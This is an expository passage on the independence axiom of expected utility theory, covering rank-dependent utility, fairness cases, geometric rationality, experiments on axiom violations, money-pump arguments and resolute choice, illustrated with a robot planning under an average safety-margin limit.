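Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, makes this idea precise. It ranks the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, and starts from the utility of the worst. It then adds each step up in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that far:

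V = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ)·[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

The sum starts at the second-worst outcome, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only a quarter.

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same formula in her risk-weighted expected utility theory, but as an account of rational choice. Someone with r(p) = p² can correctly believe that an improvement has a 50 per cent chance of happening and still give it a weight of only 0.25 when she evaluates the whole gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. The others are infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare, and imprecise probabilities.

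The Allais pattern appears when the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p².

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| 2B | 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.0200 |

Expected utility is higher for 1B and 2B, while risk-weighted utility is higher for 1A and 2B. In both pairs, switching from A to B lowers the chance of winning at least a million by one percentage point. This reduces risk-weighted utility by 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100 to 99 per cent, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11 to 10 per cent. The chance of winning five million adds 0.01 in both cases, which is less than the first loss but more than the second.

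Rank-dependent utility keeps independence only for gambles that rank the tickets in the same order. The Allais gambles do not all share one order, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12–100 under 1B but more under 2A.

With r(p) = p², a mixture is never better than its best part, but it can be worse than all its parts. For example, a sure utility of 0.25 and a fair gamble between utilities of 0 and 1 both have a risk-weighted utility of 0.25, but an even mixture of the two has only 0.1875. A cautious person can therefore have a reason to reject a coin toss between two equally good options.

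This kind of caution gives a designer who likes histories 12 and 21 equally no reason to forbid a toss between them. If both histories have a utility of 1, so does every mixture of them, and a toss carries no risk of a worse result. Caution of this kind also gives no one a reason to insist on a toss.

### One gift and two children

Fairness does give a reason to care about the mixture. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant.

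Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument in 1967 with a case in which only one of two people can receive a good. The recipient has a utility of 1 and the other person has a utility of 0. If both people count equally, the total is 1 whether the group gives the good to the first person or tosses a coin. Under Harsanyi's assumptions the group must therefore be indifferent, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. He was willing to accept independence for a person's own choices but not for society's, because society may also care about how it reaches a decision.

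Machina gave a domestic version in 1989. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter or her son. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. If the child who loses asks for another toss, she refuses. She values both children having had a chance, and they have already had it, so another toss would not make the result any better.

In the LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), Andrew Critch, writing as Academian, discusses a parent who would rather toss a coin to decide whether her son or her daughter gets a free car than give it to either child outright. This preference violates independence. Including the toss in the outcome would remove the conflict, but Critch notes that it would also undermine the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the randomness comes from.

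Critch's main reply is that the parent's preference for the toss may be too weak for her to give up anything for it. Suppose she can choose a draw that gives each child a 49 per cent chance of the car but leaves a 2 per cent chance that nobody gets it. If she would rather give the car to her son outright, she isn't willing to accept even that 2 per cent chance for the sake of fairness. Critch suggests reading the axioms as covering only "strong" preferences, those for which someone would give up some chance of the things that matter most in the situation. The parent can then count as indifferent between giving the car to her son, giving it to her daughter and tossing a coin, and still choose the toss when it doesn't risk leaving both children without the car. She can also give her son the car now and favour her daughter on a later occasion.

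This way she gives up less by following the axiom, but her full ranking still violates it, because she ranks a mixture above both its parts even if she uses the toss only to break ties. A list of expected utilities that she compares in order can't represent this either, because such rankings satisfy independence. Critch accepts that neither theory can usefully model a preference for uncertainty in itself, but he thinks calling such a preference rational would be a step backwards. A parent who would accept the 2 per cent risk to get a fair draw has a strong preference, so Critch's reply doesn't cover her.

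A designer's options depend on how strongly she prefers a fair toss. If fairness only breaks ties, she can reward both results equally and instruct the agent to toss a coin whenever they tie, which loses no expected reward. If she would give up reward for a fair toss, she needs a different objective or a different place for the coin toss.

### A couple choosing a city

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, rejects independence for a similar reason. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much more than Boston, and Alice would like the two about equally. They decide to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta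 if it doesn't. The chance of California already makes the plan very good for Bob in expectation, so they let Alice have her preference if there is no offer.

If the couple is a single agent, it violates independence. It prefers Boston to Atlanta, but when each is mixed with an 80 per cent chance of California, it prefers the mixture with Atlanta.

Garrabrant's model gives each person, or each part of a single person, a utility function Uᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The value of a lottery is

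V = Σ wᵢ · log E[Uᵢ].

Ranking lotteries by this number gives the same order as ranking them by a geometric average of the expected utilities, so Garrabrant calls the theory geometric rationality. With equal weights, multiplying the expected utilities gives the same ranking. *Unpacking geometric rationality* explains that this extends Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal.

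The following utilities reproduce the couple's choices:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Product | 3 | 8 | 20 |

Boston beats Atlanta by 8 to 3. But the order changes once California has an 80 per cent chance:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
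| California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.60 |

The reversal comes from the percentage changes in each person's utility. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 50 per cent but lowers Bob's by 75 per cent. With California in the plan, the same choice raises Alice's expected utility by 10 per cent and lowers Bob's by only about 7 per cent. A couple that added its members' expected utilities would choose Boston over Atlanta in both cases.

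Under the model, a coin toss is also the best choice for the mother with one treat. If each child has a utility of 1 with the treat and 0 without it, giving the treat to either child for certain makes the product of their expected utilities 0, while a fair toss makes it ¼.

Unlike expected utility, the model depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. If we add 10 to all of Alice's utilities, the plan with Boston scores 105.6 and the plan with Atlanta 100.04, so the couple changes its mind even though Alice's preferences among lotteries haven't changed. Nash bargaining avoids this by measuring each party's gain over what they would get without an agreement. *unpacking geometric rationality* points out that this baseline is harder to define for larger groups, because some members could form an alliance without the others.

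The same essay is wrong to suggest that taking logarithms would turn the agent into an expected-utility maximiser, because the model averages each person's utility before taking the logarithm. Kelly betting, a rule for choosing how much to stake on a gamble, takes the logarithm of wealth first and then maximises its average. It is ordinary expected-utility maximisation and satisfies independence, although the essay presents it as an example of geometric rationality.

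One reply to Garrabrant is that the couple's utility should depend on whether the offer came. Atlanta after a failed application is then a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job in California. The couple can assign more utility to Atlanta than to Boston after a failed application, and less when there was no job, without violating independence.

But in Garrabrant's model the couple also cares how likely the offer was. With the utilities above, it plans for Atlanta only if the chance of an offer is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). If Bob had a 40 per cent chance and the offer didn't come, the couple would choose Boston. The description of an outcome would therefore have to include the probability of the offer as well as whether it came, so the couple could no longer work out the value of a plan from the value of each city.

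Compensation is another possible answer. If Bob could transfer 1.5 units of utility to Alice after a move to Boston, she would have 3.5 and he would have 2.5, so both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant assumes the couple can't arrange such a transfer, which is plausible for a decision as large as where to live. When people can make such transfers, they have less reason to let fairness change the decision itself.

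Two AI systems considering a merger face a similar problem. Suppose one wants to turn most of the available matter into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into staples. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system has no reason to agree. Both might accept a successor that pursues each goal with probability ½, but if the successor strictly prefers that mixture to pursuing either goal with certainty, it violates independence.

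They can avoid this by tossing a coin they both trust and then building an ordinary maximiser for the winner's goal. Their agreement is fair, and the agent they build satisfies independence. A designer who wants a fair draw between two people can do the same by tossing the coin herself and rewarding the agent for serving the winner. This works when she can make the draw before the agent starts, but not if the agent has to make fair draws in situations she can't foresee.

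### Choosing to randomise

People also like variety, which is often compatible with independence. Someone who wants to eat at a different restaurant every night cares about the sequence of meals, and a utility function over histories can express that, just as it can express Alice's wish for opposite actions in the two-step environment. A taste for variety violates independence only when someone prefers to randomise a single choice.

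Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested this in a 2017 experiment by asking people to choose between lotteries. They repeated some questions three times in a row and told participants in advance. A large majority gave different answers to the same question at least once. People are less likely to forget their first answer or change their minds when the repetitions are consecutive than when they are far apart. If one randomly drawn answer determines the payment, choosing lottery L twice and lottery M once amounts to choosing L with probability 2/3 and M otherwise.

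An expected-utility maximiser could also vary her answers if she were indifferent between the lotteries. But some participants paid to have a coin decide for them, which an indifferent person has no reason to do, so Critch's reply does not apply to those participants.

Their reasons for paying are less clear. Some may have been hedging because they were unsure what they wanted. Others may have found the lotteries hard to compare and wanted to get the decision over with, which would cast doubt on completeness as well as independence. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for randomising in every state where it has a choice, but people who randomise to escape hard decisions would have no reason to do so when one option is clearly better.

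### Showing people their own violations

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked whether people who violate an axiom regard the violation as a mistake. Their laboratory experiment covered independence and five other axioms, and had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

First, participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They could let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence reverses a preference whenever a third lottery is mixed in. Next, participants chose between specific lotteries that often lead people to violate the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and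 a rule they had accepted. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither.

In the first part, 83 per cent accepted independence and 14 per cent accepted its opposite. But 75 per cent of those who accepted independence later violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment on independence with 500 people. In that experiment, 75 per cent accepted it and 25 per cent accepted its opposite. The table shows how people dealt with the conflicts.

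| Rule and experiment | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, across all six axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is much weaker for independence, because online participants were exactly as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite rule as to fit independence itself. Some of these changes may therefore reflect a willingness to follow any rule that people have already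 accepted.

The online results also give little support to the idea that more reflective people side with independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants a test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Among below-average scorers, 36 per cent changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17 per cent dropped the axiom. Among above-average scorers, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

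Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data separately for each axiom. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit each axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite, taking into account that several answers came from the same person. They found a clear difference only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that someone who chooses a lottery from three options also chooses it when one of the others is removed. They found no significant difference for the independence axiom in either experiment.

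Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom, but they also suggest that people may fail to recognise such violations because mixtures of lotteries are hard to think about. These explanations have opposite implications, since people can't reject a principle they haven't understood. The large share of conflicts that participants left unresolved is consistent with either explanation.

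Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the opposite rules from the design, whose presence may have made the axioms look better by comparison. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, and showed participants all their choices related to an axiom at once, whether or not there was a conflict. The main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn.

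They tested branch independence, the part of the independence axiom that the Allais choices violate, rather than the full axiom. Under branch independence, if two lotteries have a payoff in common, with the same probability, changing it to the same new amount in both should not change which lottery a person prefers. Only 40 per cent of participants accepted this axiom at first, compared with 82 per cent in Ohio, and 40 per cent violated it at least once.

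Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting it and still violating it. For branch independence, 24 per cent of participants violated the axiom intentionally and 3 per cent by mistake. The rest either never violated it in their lottery choices or behaved in ways that fit neither label. Results differed for other axioms. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations for first-order stochastic dominance, which requires preferring one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount.

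This classification makes it easier for a violation to count as intentional. If someone rejects the axiom at the start, violates it and then changes nothing, her violation counts as intentional, even if she is only tired or hasn't understood the axiom. It counts as a mistake only if she goes back and changes her choices. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted branch independence at the start, the share of clear cases classified as intentional fell from 91 to 62.5 per cent, which was not significantly different from half.

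Both experiments used small sums of money, and neither asked about fairness or coin tosses. Nielsen and Rehbeck say that their experiment cannot identify a preference for randomising. The results are therefore much more relevant to the Allais choices than to the mother with one treat or a designer who insists on a toss.

What they imply about rationality depends on the standard. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa suggested in 2010 that a choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing how it conflicts with an axiom. By that standard, violating independence is a mistake for some people and not for others, and experiments can estimate the size of each group. But most people could accept an axiom that rationality doesn't require, or reject one that it does. Many defenders of independence use a different standard, under which a preference is irrational if acting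 on it can lead to a guaranteed loss. Asking people whether they accept the axiom can't show whether violating it can lead to such a loss.

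## Whether an agent that violates independence can be exploited

Many defenders of independence appeal to money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers that gets an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew from the start which offers were coming. The agent accepts each offer because of its preferences, so the defenders conclude that those preferences are flawed.

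The robot must keep its expected safety margin at 0 or above. Its options, written as (expected reward, expected margin), are Careful (2, 0), Fast (10, −1) and Idle (0, 1). Suppose a fair coin is tossed first. On heads the robot has to idle, and on tails it chooses between Careful and Fast. Before the toss, planning Fast for tails gives (5, 0) overall, and planning Careful gives (1, 0.5). Both plans meet the limit, so the robot plans Fast, which has the higher expected reward. But if it applies the limit afresh after tails, Fast breaks the limit, so the robot takes Careful and ends up with the plan it ranked lower before the toss, (1, 0.5).

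### Hammond's conditions

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) derives independence from conditions that rule out this kind of switch. According to Isaac Levi, Hammond thought much of the controversy over the axiom would end if people saw what follows from judging acts by their consequences, a principle almost nobody questions.

The conditions concern decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. A 2026 forum post with the same title as the paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, lists them in plain language. (The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the list, and Hammond called it a very good summary.) Three of them are enough for independence:

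- Consequentialism: if two trees put the same lotteries within reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
- Consistency: at each choice, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the agent has at least one acceptable option at every choice in every finite tree.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and faces a decision tree in which chance leads to C with probability 1 − p and otherwise to a choice between A and B. By consistency, it picks A if it reaches that choice, so the tree gives it the lottery pA + (1 − p)C. A second tree offers a direct choice between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so by consequentialism the agent must choose pA + (1 − p)C in the second tree too. This is independence for strict preferences. If A and B are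 both acceptable, then both mixtures are acceptable by the same reasoning.

The robot reverses its preference between Careful and Fast when each is mixed with Idle, so it has to break one of the conditions. A robot that put safety strictly first would not have to break any, because it would choose Careful both before and after the toss. Hammond needs a fourth condition, continuity, to rule out strict priorities and derive expected utility.

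*On The Independence Axiom* presents the argument with two premises, dynamic consistency (the agent carries out its plans) and consequentialism (each choice depends only on what can still happen). The essay uses "consequentialism" for roughly what Hammond calls consistency.

A commenter on the forum post questions what the result shows about completeness. Hammond assumes that the agent always finds some option acceptable, so a complete ranking can describe its behaviour. This does not mean that an agent ought to be able to compare all its options when it deliberates.

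### Regretting the consequences

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. Gilboa's standard allows people to regret having followed an axiom, but Hammond asks whether they would regret the consequences of their actions.

Hammond takes an example from Savage. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond calls such a consequence predictably regrettable, by which he means the result of a mistake that the person could have seen in advance, not bad luck or the feeling of regret.

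Hammond proves that if an agent's preferences between pairs of options can explain its behaviour in every finite decision tree as avoiding such mistakes, then those preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence. The result requires every chance branch in the trees to have positive probability. If a branch had probability zero, the agent's choice there would not affect the overall lottery, so every option on that branch would be acceptable. Consistency would then make every option acceptable everywhere, so no agent could regret any choice.

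### Paying twice and paying in advance

The robot loses reward by changing its mind, even when nobody tries to exploit it. How much a trader can extract from the robot depends on whether it foresees the change.

Suppose the robot starts with an arrangement to take Careful on tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to change the arrangement to Fast for 1 unit of reward. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to change it back for another unit. A naive robot, which plans without considering whether it will keep to the plan, accepts each offer. It ends up with Careful minus 2 units on tails and Idle minus 1 unit on heads, so it is worse off in both cases than if it had refused to trade.

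A sophisticated robot predicts its later choices by backward induction, working from the last choice to the first. It sees that it would pay to switch back, so it turns down the first offer. The first version of *On The Independence Axiom* therefore counted sophisticated choice as a way to avoid money pumps. Thornley pointed out in a comment that such an agent can still pay for something it could have had for free, and the essay now includes a correction.

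A second offer works against the sophisticated robot. This time the robot starts with no arrangement and is free to choose on tails. Before the toss, the trader offers to lock in Fast for 3 units, due whichever way the coin lands. The robot predicts that without the deal it would take Careful and get (1, 0.5). It prefers the (2, 0) it would get by locking in Fast, so it pays. If it had taken Fast on tails without the deal, it would have had (5, 0).

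| Robot | No offers | Offers to switch and switch back | Offer to lock in Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Sophisticated | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
| Resolute | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | (5, 0) |

The resolute robot chooses a plan for the whole tree and then carries it out without re-evaluating. In the first scheme, it starts with Careful and pays the trader once to switch to Fast, because the switch is worth more than 1 unit, but it refuses to switch back.

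The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agents in these arguments treat every choice as their last when they could look at the whole decision tree. That fairly describes the naive robot, but the sophisticated robot looks at the whole tree and still pays, because foresight doesn't help an agent that won't follow its plan.

Philosophers found a similar result for cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A weakness of the original argument is that its backward induction assumes the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by using decision problems in which backward induction always recommends an option that ends the problem. The lock-in offer also has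 this form, since no choices remain once the robot has paid.

### Gustafsson's decision tree

Gustafsson asks how much a sequential argument must assume to support each version of independence. His simplest argument needs only two principles and a tree like the robot's.

The Principle of Prospect Guidance forbids following a plan when the agent prefers the prospect of another available plan. It applies now and at every point the agent can reach. Before the toss, it forbids the robot's plan to take Careful, and after tails it forbids taking Fast, so the robot breaks the principle whatever it does. According to the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, there is no possible situation in which rational preferences force anyone to break a requirement of rationality. Together, the two principles imply that the robot's preferences are irrational.

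This argument works against anyone who prefers A to B but reverses the preference when a third lottery is mixed into both. The Allais choices need not include such a reversal, because someone can choose 1A and 2B without preferring a sure million to a 10/11 chance of five million, or the other way round. Gustafsson therefore uses a larger tree and two more principles:

- Continuity of Strict Preference: if someone prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when every prize in it becomes slightly worse.
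- The Weak Principle of Equiprobable Dominance: one lottery is better than another if their outcomes can be paired so that each pair has equal probabilities and the first lottery's outcome is always the better one.

The tree starts with a fair coin. On heads, the agent chooses between 1A for a $1,000 fee and 1B for free. On tails, it chooses between 2B for the same fee and 2A for free. Suppose the fee is too small to change either preference. An agent with the Allais preferences then pays on heads to get the sure million and on tails to get the chance of five million. The table compares this plan with never paying.

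| Plan | Five million | One million | Nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A on heads, 2B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1,000 |
| 1B on heads, 2A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | None |

The two plans give the same chances of the same prizes, but the first always costs $1,000. By dominance, the agent must prefer never paying. Prospect Guidance therefore rules out the plan of paying both times, but it also rules out refusing to pay at either choice, so the agent can't satisfy it.

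Risk aversion doesn't justify the payment, since the more expensive plan is no safer. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. He also answers a possible objection, that the agent has nothing to decide before the coin lands, by adding an earlier choice between entering the tree and taking the more expensive lottery directly. The agent ends up with the more expensive lottery whichever it chooses.

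The same tree works against a pattern of preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair, so it plays the same role as tickets 12–100 in the Allais gambles.

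Gustafsson's assumptions grow with the strength of the conclusion, and only the versions in the last row are strong enough for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem:

| Version of independence | What the argument assumes | Rules out the Allais choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strict preference | Prospect Guidance and Preferential Invulnerability | No |
| Constant prospects | The same, plus Continuity of Strict Preference and weak dominance | Yes |
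| Strong strict preference, equal preference and the biconditional | The same with strong dominance, plus completeness and transitivity | Yes |

Strong dominance requires a lottery to become worse when even one of its possible outcomes becomes worse and the rest stay the same. A designer who counts every crash rate up to 1 per cent as equally good rejects this, because she doesn't mind a few safe trips turning into crashes if the rate stays within the limit. The two weaker arguments don't apply to her, since a lower crash rate is always at least as good to her and she never reverses a preference. Only the last argument applies, and it depends on strong dominance, which she would have to be persuaded to accept. She may be easy to persuade, since she does think a crash is worse than a safe trip.

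Gustafsson acknowledges that the last argument relies on notably stronger assumptions. In 2020 he doubted that arguments of this kind could establish completeness, but he has since proposed one.

### Keeping to the plan

All these arguments assume that after tails, the robot should compare Careful with Fast as if there had never been a coin. Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* rejects this assumption and sets out the theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent may take an option that looks worse than another one still available, because it belongs to the plan that was best for the whole tree. *On The Independence Axiom* adopts this position. Hammond's premises together imply independence, so an agent that drops one of them can violate the axiom, and a trader cannot exploit an agent that always carries out its plans.

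Machina gives an everyday example that casts doubt on the same assumption. A mother has one treat and tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets it. If she considered only what could still happen, she would be in the same position after each toss as before it. She would prefer tossing again to handing over the treat, so neither child would ever get it. Machina concludes that she may take the earlier toss into account. Gustafsson replies that the example doesn't require this, because getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. If outcomes are described that way, she can judge each choice by its consequences alone.

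Garrabrant uses his example of the couple to reply to the money-pump argument. They plan to move to Atlanta if Bob's job offer in California falls through, although they would have chosen Boston if California had never been a possibility. Suppose the offer falls through and someone lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they accepted, they would be paying to undo their own plan. But they don't want to switch, because Bob's wishes are well satisfied in the cases where he gets the job, so he can give way in this one.

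Garrabrant calls the couple updateless because they learn that the job is gone but still care about the cases where Bob got it. An updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan. If the job offer had come and gone before the couple thought about Atlanta or Boston, they could still work out which policy they would have chosen in advance and follow it. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant calls expected utility maximisation "a mistake". As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that an agent stops caring about the possibilities its observations have ruled out.

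However, being updateless does not by itself violate independence. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted you would pay on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, though once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you $100. An updateless agent pays because it maximises expected money over whole policies. An agent needs a further reason, such as the couple's concern for fairness, to rank the policies in a way that violates the axiom.

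### Objections to resolute choice

In his comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley summarises Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice as a dilemma. If the robot still prefers Careful when it takes Fast, it acts against its preferences. If adopting the plan made it prefer Fast, it has escaped the loss by giving up the preferences that the argument was against.

Gustafsson considers other ways of being resolute. An agent might be unable to depart from a plan once it has adopted it, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. But then the agent has an option that the original tree did not contain, and a trader can charge for it, as in the lock-in offer.

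Alternatively, the robot might care about keeping its plans. Taking Fast as planned would then be a different outcome from Fast alone, and taking Careful against the plan would be a different outcome from Careful alone. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, because once the coin has landed tails, the reasons for the plan that had to do with heads no longer apply. He likewise rejects a preference for not being money-pumped, because the chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost once it has gone.

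The reply to Thornley describes an agent whose preferences concern the whole course of events. Such an agent never preferred Careful after tails, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. The disagreement is about whether the robot's ranking of Careful alone above Fast alone, which covers lotteries as seen from the start, also applies halfway through a tree. Gustafsson assumes that it does because he thinks a possibility that can no longer happen gives no reason to do anything. If he is right, at least the weakest version of independence follows with few further assumptions.

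*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), by Wlodek Rabinowicz, takes a position between these two. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because the requirements of rationality apply to each action and not to the whole sequence. Rationality might still permit resoluteness, so to show that every violation of independence is irrational, a defender of the axiom needs the stronger claim that being resolute is a mistake.

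### When the other branch is real

The claim that lost possibilities don't matter is most plausible when only one branch happens. Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), a forum post, describes cases where more than one happens. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when in the world one is, rather than about what the world is like.

In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one does, and you have no idea which. Since you and the copy are in the same position, you will both press the same button. Buttons A and B each have a 50% chance of protecting you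 both, while button C is certain to protect one of you.

You don't know whether you are the original, so pressing C gives you an even chance of each vaccine. You prefer this mixture to either of its parts, which independence forbids. The violation disappears if the outcome includes what happens to both of you, because C then leads with certainty to the two of you getting different vaccines. But as Dai notes, the probability of being the original then no longer affects the decision.

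Many limits on averages resemble this case. If a company runs 10,000 copies of the robot and wants to keep their average margin at 0 or above, about half of them will idle while the other half choose between Careful and Fast. A robot that goes Fast after tails relies on other robots that are actually idling. Gustafsson's objection that the heads branch is gone doesn't apply to the company, because it can treat the whole fleet as one outcome. The objection applies much better to a single robot that runs only once.

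In the comments on the post, Vladimir Nesov extends Dai's point to every kind of uncertainty. He suggests that agents should choose one overall strategy that includes all their actions, and that agents in different possible worlds can benefit by each doing something for the other. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that in counterfactual mugging you should keep your $100 because nothing you do on tails can earn money on heads. Dai later wrote that the question about independence led in part to updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents that choose whole policies. The first version of that theory still used expected utility, as a placeholder, for uncertainty about mathematics.

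### Two ways to fix the robot

The robot can avoid its loss without giving up its limit on the average margin. One way is to work out the best policy before the toss and follow it. The robot then takes Fast on tails and gets (5, 0).

This works only if the robot does not replan after the toss using the original limit. Many control systems replan at every step because their predictions are imperfect and new observations help. This robot could still replan if it reconsidered the whole problem each time, including the branch that did not happen. The designer must also accept a margin of −1 in every run that lands tails.

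The other way is to put the remaining margin in the state. Let W(x, m) be the highest expected reward the robot can get from situation x onward if its expected margin from there must be at least m. Before the toss it has to split its limit between the two branches:

W(start, 0) = max [½·W(heads, m₁) + ½·W(tails, m₂)], where ½·m₁ + ½·m₂ ≥ 0.

On heads the robot idles and has a margin of 1, so m₁ can be as high as 1 and m₂ as low as −1. If the coin lands tails, the robot reads its new limit of −1 from the state, and this limit allows Fast. The robot will reach the same answer however often it replans. Calculating W for every possible limit takes more computation than ordinary planning, but the same backward method applies.

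Unlike a running total of rewards, though, the number in the state depends on more than what has happened so far. After tails, nothing has yet affected the margin, and the limit of −1 comes from what the robot would have done on heads. If idling gave a margin of only 0.2, the limit on tails would be −0.2, and the robot would take Fast with probability 0.2 and Careful otherwise, for an expected reward of 3.6 on tails. No sensor can measure the number, so someone has to calculate it from a model of the whole tree.

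Both methods change what the robot does after the toss so that its behaviour matches the ranking of lotteries it had before, but that ranking still violates independence.

### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, much reasoning about advanced AI assumes that a sufficiently rational agent maximises expected utility. Its examples include work on whether AI systems will accept correction and how they could learn human values. The usual argument for this assumption is that other agents can exploit anyone who violates the axioms, and that a capable agent would not let that happen.

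Part of this inference is sound. An agent that violates independence through a reversal, has foresight and compares its options afresh at every step will sometimes pay for what it could have had for free. If it notices, it has a reason to change something. It could change by becoming resolute or by carrying extra information in its state, as the robot can, so the inference also needs an argument against those solutions. Gustafsson's objections are such an argument, but they concern what is rational, so they give an engineer who wants a robot to meet its average limit no reason to avoid commitment.

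Hammond and Gustafsson also consider every possible tree, while an actual agent meets only some of them. An agent loses no money from a preference that would lose money only in trees it never faces. This matters a great deal for predicting what training will produce, but not for judging whether the preference is rational, because Preferential Invulnerability covers possible situations too.

Training may favour resolute behaviour. Suppose the designer trains the robot on whole runs, including the toss, and scores each policy by its average reward and margin. The policy that takes Fast on tails scores (5, 0) and the one that takes Careful scores (1, 0.5), so training selects the first. The robot learns what to do on tails without applying the limit again after the toss. The conflict returns only if the robot later replans with that limit or starts its runs after the toss, at the choice between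 Fast and Careful.

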